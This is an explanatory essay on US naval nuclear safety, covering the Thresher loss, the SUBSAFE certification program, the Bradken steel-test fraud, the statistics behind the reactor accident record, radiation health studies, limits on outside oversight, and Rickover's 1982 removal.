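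Rule's account is also incomplete. The first apparent attempt to blow the tanks began about a minute before the pumps stopped, so something had already alarmed the crew. Rule infers that they could no longer use the engines, but he cannot say what made the electrical supply unstable. The Day's *'Minor difficulties' enigma remains 55 years after Thresher tragedy* suggests that the instability could have resulted from the crew's efforts to stop a leak, and that the stern planes, which tilt the submarine up or down, had already given trouble.

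Bryant's team takes a middle position, estimating in another U.S. Naval Institute article that Thresher was about 20,000 pounds too heavy as it passed 1,300 feet, probably because of leaks and a failure to pump out enough water on the way down. By the court's formula, a two-inch hole would have let in that much water in less than a minute, and a half-inch hole in about thirteen minutes. A leak of the smaller size could have made the submarine dangerously heavy without the violent jet that Rule says was absent.

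Bryant sued for the court of inquiry's records in 2019, and the U.S. Navy released the first part of *Thresher Court of Inquiry* (2020) in September 2020. More than 4,000 pages are now public. Bryant concluded that there had been no cover-up, according to The Independent's *Skipper* (2021).

The records show that the yard stopped testing joints after rejecting about one in seven and that a long ballast blow failed on a sister ship, but they do not prove that a pipe burst on April 10. The acoustic chart that Rule showed the court is missing, and he says the one the Navy released in its place is a different chart. The court warned that people might come to accept conjecture as fact. Forty years later, Sullivan still said the exact cause was unknown.

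### Rickover's part

Hours before Thresher's first sea trials in 1961, Rickover agreed that the submarine should run its coolant pumps at fast speed on deep dives, so that it could accelerate toward the surface in an emergency. The battery could power the pumps at slow speed but not at fast speed. If the steam-driven generators failed while the pumps were running fast, the pumps would stop and the reactor would scram.

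Rickover testified that after a scram, the heat left in the plant could make enough steam to drive a submarine to the surface. Naval Reactors had written a procedure for this and authorized it for the first ballistic-missile submarine, George Washington, but not for Thresher. Thresher's crew had to shut off the steam to the engine room after a scram, which kept the reactor from cooling too quickly but left the ship without its main engines.

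According to the Naval Submarine League, the Navy revised its emergency procedures within weeks to let crews use the remaining steam for propulsion. Naval Reactors also introduced a faster way to restart a reactor after a scram.

The court thought that if the turbines had kept driving Thresher a little longer, it could have surfaced despite almost any pipe rupture. So the loss of propulsion was crucial whether a pipe or an electrical supply failed first. The old procedure protected the reactor when the danger to the ship was greater. But Rickover had paid more attention to the depth problem than many others had. He told the court that he had found the original 1961 plan for deep dives unsafe and had it changed so that the submarine would descend more slowly.

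Searchers found no radioactivity above the normal background level, either in the water or in the debris they recovered.

### What SUBSAFE controls

The Bureau of Ships started SUBSAFE in June 1963 and issued its certification rules that December. Changes to the ships included a new emergency blow system, which sends air to the ballast tanks by a shorter path with fewer restrictions. Shipyards also gradually replaced brazed joints with welded ones.

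The program is meant to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull and its fittings will keep the sea out and that the crew can recover if water gets in. Everything critical to either purpose lies inside the SUBSAFE certification boundary, including the hull, the seawater pipes and their valves, the high-pressure air system and the controls for the diving planes. Diagrams in each submarine's boundary books show which parts are inside. Fire safety, weapons and reactors have separate programs, so SUBSAFE's staff can concentrate on flooding.

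A part inside the boundary needs objective quality evidence, meaning recorded, checkable proof that the part or the work meets its specification. Examples include weld records, pressure-test results and signed assembly forms. Sullivan told Congress that a submarine cannot be certified without this evidence, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The court had struggled to work out which of Thresher's seawater joints the yard had pressure-tested because the records were poor.

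The Navy requires a procedure called re-entry control for any work that reopens the boundary. The paperwork identifies the job and the standards that apply, and the people who authorize, perform and test the work all sign for it. Certification would soon mean little if a mechanic could open and close a pipe at sea without a record. Crews and shipyards must also inspect critical parts at set intervals, because a valve that was sound at delivery can corrode.

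### One valve's certification

Suppose a submarine in overhaul needs a new valve where a seawater cooling pipe passes through the hull. The job would run roughly like this:

1. A planner finds the valve in the boundary book. The work order and the purchase contract must therefore include the SUBSAFE requirements.
2. A foundry casts the valve's body and tests samples of the metal for composition and strength. The records carry the same identifying number as the casting.
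3. The shipyard checks the valve against those records when it arrives and stores it where nobody can confuse it with ordinary stock.
4. Before anyone removes the old valve, a supervisor authorizes the re-entry and signs.
5. Qualified workers install the new valve. They record how tightly they fastened each bolt, and an inspector checks the work.
6. Test engineers put the valve under pressure, open and close it, and record the results.
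7. Someone who did not do the work reviews the records. The yard and the Navy's supervising office each certify that the work complies.
8. Auditors check a sample of the records and installed parts from the whole overhaul, which may or may not include this valve.
9. A senior official reviews the submarine's complete package and certifies it for sea trials. A second review follows the trials, before the submarine can operate without restrictions.

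If the form for the bolts is missing, the valve is not certified, even if it does not leak. The yard has to repeat enough of the work or testing to create new evidence. Rickover had applied the same rule to Nautilus's steam pipes in 1954. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine, so if the foundry later reports a bad batch, engineers can find every valve made from it.

### Two audits and three authorities

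Auditors examine ships and organizations separately. A certification audit covers one submarine at the end of construction or a major overhaul. A functional audit covers an organization, such as a shipyard or an engineering office, and checks whether its procedures and daily work can produce parts that meet certification requirements. The headquarters that runs SUBSAFE also undergoes functional audits.

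SUBSAFE also divides authority among three officials:

| Official | Main job | Limit on the official's power |
|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Delivers the submarine, on cost and schedule | Cannot relax a technical requirement |
| Technical authority | Sets the requirements and approves any exception | Does not run the project |
| Safety and quality office | Manages SUBSAFE and audits compliance | Does not set the technical standards |

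If the valve's wall were slightly thinner than the drawing allows and a replacement would take six months, the program manager might badly want to use the valve anyway. Only the technical authority, an engineer who must identify the risk and answer for the decision, can approve the exception. The safety office checks that everyone has followed the rules. When the program manager presents the submarine for certification, the technical authority and the safety office must both attend and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.

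Rickover had told Congress that dividing responsibility in government leaves nobody to blame. SUBSAFE reduces that risk by having each official sign for a defined decision. It also improves on his system by not relying on one person to weigh the schedule against safety. But all three offices belong to the same command, so strong pressure from the top to work faster could affect them all.

Audits and a series of faulty components had raised doubts about the quality of SUBSAFE work, and a review began in 1984. The next year the command made the safety office independent within its submarine directorate. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency. Reviewers found complacency and people who were again treating standards as goals, which the Thresher court had criticized at Portsmouth in 1963. At annual training, SUBSAFE staff now listen to a recording of a submarine's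 hull collapsing. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014), a retired admiral's briefing on SUBSAFE, lists ignorance, arrogance and complacency among the program's main challenges.

### How much did SUBSAFE change?

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, Scorpion, which went down in May 1968 with 99 men. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, and the Navy has never lost a submarine that was. At the old rate, it would have lost about 21 in the 63 years since SUBSAFE began.

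This comparison exaggerates SUBSAFE's effect. The earlier figure includes losses of small, primitive submarines and accidents that the program was never meant to prevent. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost only two other submarines. Cochino sank in 1949 after battery explosions and fires, and Stickleback sank in 1958 after a collision with a surface ship. So at most one submarine, Thresher, was lost to flooding in about 18 years. At that rate, one would expect three or four more such losses by now. The absence of any is encouraging, but a rate based on a single ship is very uncertain.

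The Navy made many other changes in the same period. It immediately limited all submarines to 500 feet until it had reviewed each one. It gave crews new guidance on safe combinations of speed and depth, and the new rules for scrams. It also retired its diesel submarines, which spent more time on or near the surface, where ships could hit them. Some of these changes would probably have saved lives even without a certification program.

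Near misses are better evidence of SUBSAFE's effect than losses because there were more of them. The court of inquiry listed flooding failures on eight submarines, including Thresher, before Thresher's last dive. If such failures became rare once shipyards had to document every joint, SUBSAFE deserves much of the credit. The Navy does not appear to publish a count of these failures that would show whether they did.

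In January 2005 the submarine San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor and tearing open its forward ballast tanks. The main hull held, and the crew blew the tanks and reached the surface. The accident is good evidence for SUBSAFE's approach to strong hulls and fast ballast blows, but weaker evidence for the value of its paperwork.

The loss of Scorpion is weak evidence for or against SUBSAFE. Sullivan told Congress that the program would not have prevented it. Rule argues in the Naval Submarine League's *Why the Scorpion Propeller and Shaft Separated from the Hull* that the main battery exploded, and others have blamed a torpedo. If either explanation is right, the loss does not count against SUBSAFE or show that certification would have saved the ship.

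The count also depends on what "lost" means. Guitarro sank at a shipyard pier in 1969 while under construction, because workers let water into it at both ends. The Navy raised it and later put it into service. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to Miami, and the Navy scrapped it. Neither case counts against SUBSAFE's record, since Guitarro was unfinished and Miami burned, but both were serious failures of shipyard safety.

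### False records at Bradken

The most serious known failure of SUBSAFE's evidence involved steel castings that Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made for submarine hulls. The foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified laboratory results for the strength and toughness of more than 240 batches of steel, about half of those the foundry made for the Navy. The false results went back to the 1980s, before Bradken bought the foundry, and continued until 2017.

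In a toughness test, a swinging hammer breaks a notched metal bar, and the machine measures how much energy the bar absorbs. Steel becomes more brittle as it gets colder. The Navy required some tests at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit, far colder than any seawater, to leave a wide safety margin against the hull cracking in a collision or an explosion. Thomas told investigators that she had changed some failing results to passes because she thought testing at that temperature was "stupid". The Navy did not know she had overridden its requirement, so it could not review her decision.

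Each false result looked like objective quality evidence because it had the right numbers and a signature. A shipyard that compared the casting with its papers would have found that they matched. Later signers could not catch the fraud because they relied on the same false test. In 2017, a colleague in the laboratory noticed that someone had altered test cards. Bradken told the Navy but at first suggested that the discrepancies were not fraud.

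The company agreed in 2020 to pay $10.9 million to settle the case. Thomas pleaded guilty to fraud, and in 2022 a judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison. Prosecutors said the Navy had to spend more on monitoring and maintenance to keep the affected submarines safe, but they did not claim that any hull had failed.

An independent laboratory could have caught the fraud much earlier by cutting samples from a few finished castings and repeating the tests. This costs more than reading certificates and can destroy part of the casting, but it would not have depended on Thomas's honesty. No submarine with Bradken's steel sank during the decades of fraud, so the Navy's record of sinkings could not have revealed it.

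## What the accident record shows and who can check it

Naval Reactors' accident record has much the same weakness as the Navy's record of sinkings. A long run without a disaster is evidence of safety, but it does not show how close the program has come to one. Most of the evidence also comes from the program itself.

### What the program claims

In 1979 Rickover told the House subcommittee that there had "never been an accident involving a naval reactor" and that no release of radioactivity had significantly affected the environment. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's 2025 handbook still says that the program has had no "adverse effect on human health or on the quality of the environment", and puts the distance "safely steamed on nuclear power" at 177 million miles.

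The fleet adds nearly a hundred reactor-years a year, so the program's December 2024 count of 7,600 should have passed 7,700 around the end of 2025. The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a local newspaper story that appears to repeat the Navy's own text, reports more than 7,700 reactor-years from 273 reactors. The fleet had traveled 179 million miles by April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

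Others word the claim differently. Jill Hruby, then head of the Energy Department agency that houses the program, described a "near flawless safety record" in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*. WTOP's *America 250* (2026) credits Rickover with "no reactor-related accidents leading to loss of life at sea". WTOP's claim is harder to defend than the program's own, because Thresher's reactor went into emergency shutdown minutes before the submarine sank, and the loss of propulsion contributed to the deaths of 129 people.

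### What counts as a reactor accident

The program uses "reactor accident" to mean core damage followed by an uncontrolled release of fission products. A coolant leak does not count, nor does a scram, even one that endangers the ship. Damaged fuel would not count either if the fission products stayed inside the reactor system.

Civilian operators report much smaller events. On the International Atomic Energy Agency's seven-level scale for nuclear events, levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". A single worker's dose above the annual limit can be enough for a level 2 rating. The Navy does not appear to publish ratings of its own events on this scale.

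A narrow definition of "accident" is reasonable for deciding whether a naval reactor has ever endangered a city. It is less useful for judging how well the program is doing, because a fleet with many close calls and a fleet with none would both report zero accidents.

The program does track smaller events. In their report on radiation exposure, Mueller and colleagues explain that it treats anything in radioactive work that someone could have done better as a "deficiency". It calls more serious deficiencies "radiological incidents" and reports them to senior headquarters staff and the director. Over the years the program has lowered the threshold for an incident so that people keep reporting ever smaller mistakes. This is sensible management, but Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the number of incidents useless for measuring progress.

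They rely instead on an Energy Department rule that requires a formal investigation whenever an event exposes someone to 10 rem or more of external radiation, twice the federal annual limit for a worker. The program says it has never had such an event. The rule has hardly changed, so the test is consistent over time, but a lot can go wrong in a reactor plant without anyone receiving 10 rem.

### Leaks and spills

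Several coolant leaks have become public. These are among the best known:

- **Dace, December 1971:** About 500 gallons of reactor coolant spilled into the Thames River near New London, Connecticut, while sailors were transferring it to the support ship Fulton.
- **Guardfish, April 1973:** Coolant leaked inside the submarine while it was submerged about 370 miles from Puget Sound. The crew surfaced, aired out the ship and repaired the leak. Four men went to a naval hospital for monitoring.
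- **Puffer, May 1978:** Someone opened a valve by mistake and released up to 500 gallons of radioactive water in the Puget Sound area.
- **Houston, June 2006 to July 2008:** A valve leaked tiny amounts of radioactive water for about two years, including during port visits in Japan, Guam and Hawaii. Workers found the fault in dry dock at Pearl Harbor, after water from the valve spilled on a sailor's leg.

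The first three appear in *Naval Accidents 1945–1988*, a chronology that William Arkin and Joshua Handler published in 1989 for Greenpeace and the Institute for Policy Studies. They worked largely from press reports and from Navy records released under the Freedom of Information Act.

The Navy itself announced the Houston leak in August 2008. It first thought the leak had begun that year, then moved the date back to 2006. It put the total release at less than half a microcurie (18,500 atomic decays per second) and compared that to the natural radioactivity in a bag of fertilizer. Local officials in Japan complained that Japan's foreign ministry had been slow to tell them about the leak.

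A spill's volume means little unless its radioactivity is also known. Mueller and colleagues write in their report on harbors that all the Navy's nuclear ships and bases together have released less than 0.002 curie within 12 miles of shore in every year since 1971. That figure covers long-lived materials that give off gamma rays, chiefly cobalt-60. It leaves out tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen, and anything that decays within hours.

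For the year's total to stay below 0.002 curie, the 500 gallons (about 1,900 liters) of water in either the Dace or the Puffer spill must have contained less than about a millionth of a curie per liter (0.002 ÷ 1,900). That is plausible for coolant that has passed through the ship's filters, but the Navy does not appear to have published measurements of either spill. Rickover gave Congress the same limit in 1979. The reports therefore support a claim that releases have stayed very small, but an outsider cannot tell from this figure whether they have risen or fallen since.

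The accident count also excludes the two lost submarines, although each sank with a reactor aboard. Expeditions sampled near both wrecks several times up to 1998. The sediment contained cobalt-60 from the coolant, at less than a tenth of the level of natural radioactivity, but the expeditions found no sign that fission products had escaped from the fuel.

### What zero accidents can prove

Suppose every reactor has the same probability *r* of an accident in each year. The chance of no accidents in *N* reactor-years is then about e^(−*rN*). To find how high *r* could plausibly be, set this chance at 5 percent:

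- e^(−*rN*) = 0.05
- *rN* = ln 20 ≈ 3
- *r* ≈ 3/*N*

This is the 95 percent upper limit. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a record this clean would have been less than 5 percent.

| Reactor-years with no accident | Upper limit on the yearly rate | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 (Rickover's count in 1979) | 1.7 in 1,000 | 600 reactor-years |
| 7,700 (about the end of 2025) | 3.9 in 10,000 | 2,600 reactor-years |
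| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 reactor-years |

The true rate may be far below the limit. But with 97 reactors in service, a rate at the limit would mean an accident somewhere in the fleet about every 26 years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage at American power stations is a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor-year. If naval reactors only just met that benchmark, the expected number of accidents in 7,700 reactor-years would be 0.77, and the chance of seeing none would be 46 percent. The Navy would need a total of 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to show with 95 percent confidence, from experience alone, that the fleet meets the benchmark. At the present rate, that would take about 230 more years.

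The comparison also favors the Navy, because the civilian benchmark counts any core damage, while the naval definition counts only core damage with a release. Regulators generally want large releases from civilian plants to be about ten times rarer than core damage.

The accident record does not clearly show that the Navy's reactors are safer than those at American power stations, which have had one large meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If naval and civilian reactors were equally safe and had one such accident in their combined total of about 12,700 reactor-years, there would be a 39 percent chance that it happened at a civilian plant. The Navy may well be safer, but the argument for that has to rest on its design and training.

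Adding all the reactors together also wrongly assumes that they carry the same risk. The early plants had less experienced builders, and the older ships in today's fleet have had more time to corrode. A new design has almost no record of its own. The Virginia-class submarines had roughly 200 reactor-years among them by the end of 2024, counting from commissioning. Those years alone only limit the accident rate to about 1.5 per 100 reactor-years. Most of the confidence in a Virginia-class reactor must come from its resemblance to earlier ones and from tests.

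Reactor-years also include time when the ship is in port with its reactor shut down. A power station spends most of the year near full power, so a naval reactor-year usually gives the fuel less chance to overheat. Naval reactors also share suppliers, procedures and a headquarters, so one bad decision could put many of them at risk at once.

As with SUBSAFE, close calls would be more informative than accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies equipment failures and operator errors at power stations, estimates how likely each was to lead to core damage, and publishes the results. The Navy does not appear to publish anything similar. If it regularly published such estimates, with a fixed threshold, they could show whether the fleet was becoming safer even if it never had an accident.

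### Radiation doses

The most detailed public evidence concerns workers' exposure to radiation. In 2025 the program's sailors and shipyard workers received 340 rem in total, about 2 percent of the total in the peak year of 1966. Sailors averaged 0.006 rem each and shipyard workers 0.009 rem. According to Mueller and colleagues, nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1980, while more than 65,000 workers at civilian power reactors have.

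Mueller and colleagues estimate that one extra rem each for 10,000 workers might cause four additional cancer deaths, assuming that even small doses carry some risk. At that rate, the total dose of 340 rem in 2025 would eventually cause about 0.14 deaths, and the roughly 17,000 rem in 1966 would have caused about seven.

The low doses are also modest evidence against hidden core damage, provided the dose records are accurate. A serious fuel failure would spread fission products through the plant and make it harder to repair without higher doses.

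### The Portsmouth leukemia dispute

The physician Thomas Najarian and the statistician Theodore Colton challenged the program's safety record in 1978. With help from the *Boston Globe*, they examined death certificates of former workers at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard and asked relatives which of the men had done nuclear work. Among the nuclear workers, they found about twice as many cancer deaths as expected and about five times as many leukemia deaths, though the leukemia finding rested on only six deaths.

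Congress ordered the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, to investigate, and appointed an outside panel to supervise. NIOSH used the shipyard's employment and dose records instead of relatives' memories. It followed everyone who had worked there since 1952 and in 1980 reported no excess of leukemia or cancer in general. A second NIOSH study compared workers who had died of leukemia with similar workers who had not, and found no link to radiation.

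The original method had made nuclear work look more dangerous than it was, because relatives were unreliable about who had worked with radiation and their errors differed between cancer deaths and other deaths. Colton himself helped write a 1985 paper on these biases.

NIOSH kept studying the Portsmouth workers. Daniels, Taulbee and Chen (2004), in *Radiation Exposure Assessment for Portsmouth Naval Shipyard Health Studies*, reconstructed the doses of 13,475 of them, correcting for records that overstated the dose. A 2005 study found that radiation workers were as likely as other Americans to die of leukemia, but that their risk rose slightly with dose. NIOSH estimated that the average lifetime dose, about 1 rem, raised a worker's chance of dying of leukemia from 0.33 to 0.36 percent. This estimate is very uncertain because only 34 of the 11,791 radiation workers had died of leukemia. A larger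 study in 2007 that added four Energy Department sites found a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

Johns Hopkins University studied workers at eight shipyards, including Portsmouth. Its 2022 update covered 372,047 workers from 1957 to 2011. Radiation workers had slightly lower death rates from cancer and leukemia than the other workers. Two 2024 papers extended the study to 437,937 workers and again found lower cancer mortality among radiation workers, though some cancers of the lungs and airways rose with radiation dose. The researchers suspected that smoking and asbestos explained the rise.

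Comparing radiation workers with other workers at the same yards is better than comparing them with the general public, which includes people too sick to work. But radiation workers had to pass a medical examination before they started, so they were probably healthier than the other workers. These studies also cannot detect very small risks. Mueller and colleagues calculate that detecting the expected excess of lung cancer would require more than 500,000 people with a dose of 1 rem each, almost twice as many as have ever done nuclear work in the naval shipyards.

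Mueller and colleagues write that all but one of the studies of Navy personnel found no link between radiation and cancer deaths. They evidently did not count two pooled studies that they also describe, both of which included Portsmouth workers. One found a small increase in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and the other found a small increase in leukemia. The evidence against the alarming 1978 result is strong, but it does not show that the radiation was harmless.

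### Counting the injury claims

The program's table of injury claims shows why it matters who keeps the record. It lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury over the program's history, and 73 of them succeeded. The Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified, mainly because the doses were so low.

In 2020 the program found that data from the Department of Veterans Affairs had been incomplete, and added 73 missing claims, 43 of them successful. In 2023 it stopped adding new veterans' claims because it thought the department was granting them without scientific grounds. According to a footnote, in 2025 alone veterans filed 1,640 claims and won 128, more than everyone had won in the program's history up to 2023.

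The Navy may be right about the science, since the department can award a claim without proof that radiation caused the illness, and nearly nine-tenths of the 2025 claims involved lifetime doses below 1 rem. But a reader who looked only at the table would see two active claims and miss the surge. To its credit, the program disclosed the change, but it also decided for itself which awards to include.

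### Who can check what

No outside body licenses a naval reactor. When Congress created an independent board in 1988 to watch over the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants, it exempted the naval program. Several organizations can still check parts of the program's work:

| Who | What they can check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Designs, crews, incident reports and contractors | It judges its own work |
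| Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its safeguards committee | The safety of the ships' reactors | They advise and cannot withhold a license |
| Government Accountability Office | Spending, management and practices at program sites | It does not approve reactors |
| Environmental Protection Agency and the states | Water, sediment and air, and sites after closure | They do not inspect operating naval reactors |
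| Congress | Budgets, testimony and classified briefings | It gets most of its technical information from the program |
| Host governments | Radiation around visiting ships | They cannot inspect the reactors |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its safeguards committee come closest to providing independent technical review, because they have people who understand reactors and are allowed to see classified designs. But both bodies depend on the program for data, and the public sees little of their advice.

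NIOSH sent its own specialists to check radiation controls at Portsmouth. In 1983 it concluded that the dose records were sound and that the probability of unreported accidents or exposures was "extremely small". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent 14 months examining the program's Energy Department facilities and found in 1991 that the laboratories were measuring and reporting radiation exposure accurately. Both checks are old and mainly concerned sites on land.

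More recent reviews have covered other subjects. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) examines the cost of cleaning up old sites. In 2005 the White House budget office gave the program its top rating, "Effective", in *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an assessment of goals and management. Neither review tested the claim that there has never been a reactor accident.

Harbors are easier for outsiders to check. In 2025 the Navy took about 1,300 sediment samples in American harbors and found no detectable cobalt-60. It sends at least nine samples a year from each harbor to an Energy Department laboratory, and some states take their own. The Environmental Protection Agency's survey results matched the Navy's, but according to Mueller and colleagues, the agency's latest harbor reports date from 2005.

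The best outside check may have come after the Navy closed its Charleston and Mare Island shipyards in 1996. At each yard, workers had found about as much of the program's radioactive material to clean up as there is in a household smoke detector. The agency and the states carried out their own surveys and agreed with the Navy's results. Those surveys would probably have found a large spill that had been hidden for decades.

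### Japan's experience with monitoring

In May 1968 Japanese instruments in Sasebo harbor recorded radiation 10 to 20 times the normal level near the American submarine Swordfish. The Navy denied that the ship had released anything, and Japanese investigators could not board it to check. After months of argument, the United States assured Japan that its submarines would not discharge coolant in Japanese ports.

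In 1974 a member of Japan's parliament revealed that the institute analyzing monitoring samples for the government had fabricated some of its results. Nuclear submarines stopped visiting for several months while Japan set up a new laboratory.

Japan still measures radiation at the three ports that the submarines use. The Navy also samples the water and sediment there, and Japan's foreign ministry posts the results, most recently in the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *U.S. Navy Report of Environmental Monitoring in Sasebo, Yokosuka, and Nakagusuku Wan* (2026). Two sets of measurements make it harder for either government to hide a release, but the Japanese can't learn from either set how close a reactor has come to an accident.

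### Secrecy and self-regulation

The Navy classifies details that could help an enemy find, damage or copy its ships, including the design and power of the reactor cores and the noise the plant makes. Much of the remaining technical information is unclassified but still withheld from the public. Outsiders therefore cannot see the incident reports that captains send to the director, crews' examination grades or most of the safety analysis. Even the Navy's public table of radioactive waste leaves out spent fuel and classified reactor parts.

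The strongest argument for letting the program regulate itself is its expertise. Few people outside it know how a submarine's reactor behaves during a rapid change of power or a crash dive, and most of those who do used to work there. An outside regulator might spend years learning what the program's staff already know, or demand changes that made a reactor safer in port but increased the danger to the ship at sea.

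Secrecy adds less to this case than it might seem to. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can hold security clearances and already review the ships, so they could have the power to refuse a license without publishing any drawings.

One weakness of self-regulation is that nobody outside the program and the Navy can fully test the program's central claim. The program defines what counts as an accident, collects the incident reports, decides which injury claims to list and writes the annual reports. Its engineers may be honest and still share a mistaken assumption about what could go wrong, which outsiders would be more likely to notice.

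In the harbor report, for example, Mueller and colleagues write that the small amounts of cesium-137 in harbor sediment cannot come from naval reactors because naval fuel retains its fission products. This assumes that the fuel hasn't leaked, which is what a skeptic would want to test. Their better argument is that the amounts match worldwide fallout from old weapons tests. They could strengthen it by also reporting cesium-134, which reactors produce in quantity and nuclear explosions hardly produce at all. Cesium-134 has a half-life of about two years, so finding it would point to a fairly recent release from a reactor.

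### What would be hard to hide

Whether the program could conceal a reactor accident depends mostly on the accident's size and location. A large release in port would be almost impossible to hide, because radioactive iodine, xenon and cesium would drift over a city where hospitals, universities and power stations have radiation detectors. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl, more than 600 miles away, before the Soviet government announced the accident.

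A badly damaged reactor would also leave other traces. The Navy would have to take the ship out of service, or give it a new core years early and explain the cost to Congress. More than a hundred sailors on a submarine, or several thousand on a carrier, would know about the damage, and some would later file injury claims with the Department of Veterans Affairs, which the program does not control. The Soviet Navy kept a fatal reactor accident on the submarine K-19 from the public for nearly thirty years, but its sailors could not go to a free press or an opposition politician, as American sailors can. Cases of falsified reactor logs and cheating on examinations in the American program have become public.

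Minor fuel damage far out at sea would be much easier to keep secret than a large release near a populated coast. The fission products might never leave the plant, the crew might not know how serious the damage was, and the evidence would go to the program's own spent-fuel facility in Idaho. The public record is therefore good evidence that no naval reactor has had such a release, but much weaker evidence that no core has ever been damaged. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewers with security clearances could examine the fuel records and report publicly whether any core has been damaged, without revealing how the fuel is made.

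## Rickover's removal and the program after 1982

Rickover thought a manager should feel that he owned his job and would keep it indefinitely. By 1981 he was 81 and had himself run Naval Reactors for more than thirty years, and nobody knew whether the office could work without him.

### How Rickover lost his job

Rickover passed the Navy's retirement age in the 1960s and stayed on through a series of presidential waivers. The last one expired on January 31, 1982, according to The New York Review of Books. The Reagan administration could remove him without dismissing him by letting the waiver lapse, which no earlier president had been willing to do.

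John Lehman, who became Navy secretary in 1981 at 38, made Rickover's retirement one of his first aims. In his memoir, *Command of the Seas*, he argued that Rickover's great achievements were behind him and that his grip on much of the Navy was now harming it. The Los Angeles Times' *Once a Visionary, He Later Took On Reactionary Role* gives the immediate causes of Rickover's removal as feuds with contractors, meddling in other Navy programs and arbitrary treatment of officers. Lehman also had a practical motive, because his goal of a 600-ship fleet depended on the shipyards that Rickover was accusing of fraud.

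An accident at sea strengthened Lehman's case. On July 27, 1981, Rickover was directing a crashback test on the first sea trials of La Jolla, a new attack submarine. In a crashback, a submarine running forward at speed reverses its propeller to stop as quickly as possible. The planes that control its depth need water flowing past them, so the crew loses much of its control as the ship slows and starts to move backward. La Jolla went deeper than planned before the crew recovered, and the Navy blamed what Rickover had done and failed to do. He had always gone on sea trials to share the risk of what he had approved, but this time he added to that risk, and the captain was badly placed to overrule him because his career depended on Rickover.

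Rickover had also lost some of his protectors. Congress had abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, and Jimmy Carter, a former officer in the program, had lost the 1980 election. Time's *Newest Sub, Oldest Sailor* reported that Lehman recommended in November 1981 that Rickover retire, days before the Navy commissioned its first Trident missile submarine. President Reagan agreed. Rickover said he first heard the news from his wife, who had heard it on the radio.

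Rickover and Lehman later met in front of Reagan. By Lehman's account, Rickover heaped insults on him while the president looked confused. *Lehman's Navy*, in The Christian Science Monitor, calls this the best scene in Lehman's book. Rickover's support still came mainly from Congress. In an oral history at the Pritzker Military Museum & Library, the retired submarine admiral Nils Thunman recalls that he and Admiral James Watkins were the only naval officers at Rickover's retirement dinner, which many members of Congress attended.

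On January 28, 1982, three days before his waiver expired, Rickover testified before Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Only three members came, according to the Los Angeles Times. He questioned whether the country needed as many submarines as the Soviet Union, since each side could already sink everything on the ocean several times over. He also doubted that nuclear power was worth the radiation it created. Williams recalls that he called nuclear-powered ships "a necessary evil" and suggested that he would "sink them all". He said he had built them because the country's safety required it.

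Lehman had his own reasons to want Rickover gone, but others also thought Rickover had stayed too long. The foreword to Duncan's history, though admiring, describes an old man who ignored his decline and drove away every likely successor. An organization built on one person's judgment needs a way to notice when that judgment fails. Naval Reactors had none of its own, so Lehman, as Navy secretary, had to force the change from outside.

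### What the 1982 order preserved

On February 1, 1982, Admiral Kinnaird McKee took over and Reagan signed Executive Order 12344. The order, whose text the Reagan Library (1982) publishes, states that its purpose is to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices". Most of its provisions match something Rickover had done by agreement, by habit or by force of personality:

| Provision | What Rickover had done |
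|---|---|
| One person heads both the Navy and the Energy Department units | Held posts in both agencies and settled their disagreements himself |
| The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion | Judged technical questions himself |
| The term is eight years | Stayed long enough to answer for his own decisions |
| An officer who becomes director is nominated for full admiral | Held that rank from 1973 |
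| The director handles the plants from research to final disposal | Took total responsibility |
| The director directly supervises Bettis and Knolls | Gave the laboratories technical direction |
| The director sets and enforces safety and radiation standards | Regulated his own reactors |
| The director runs training and must concur in the choice and assignment of key people | Interviewed officers and approved captains |
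| The director oversees purchasing, budgets and public information | Kept a business section and wrote his own letters to Congress |
| The director has direct access to both secretaries and to everyone who runs or maintains a plant | Telephoned and wrote to people without going through their superiors |

Rickover had needed a new waiver every two years, so he always had to keep his support in Congress. His successors have a fixed eight-year term, so they should outlast the Navy secretary and often the president who appointed them. The term also gives the government a natural time to replace a failing director, although the two secretaries can extend it.

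The same two secretaries, of the Navy and of Energy, can end the term early, but only if both agree. Under this rule, Lehman could not have removed Rickover without the Energy Secretary's agreement. The rule protects a director who has angered one department by stopping work or rejecting a contractor's parts. It offers much less protection against a president, who can dismiss either secretary and appoint someone more willing to agree.

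The order did not mention many of Rickover's working methods, including personal interviews, captains' letters, night-time monitor watches and going on sea trials, so a new director could have dropped them all without violating it. It also did not create an outside regulator, so the director would continue to judge the safety of his own reactors.

### From an order to a law

A president can normally revoke an executive order alone, but in October 1984 Congress passed a law that kept this order's provisions in force until another law changed them. Since then, a president who wanted to split the job in two or shorten the term has needed a majority in both houses.

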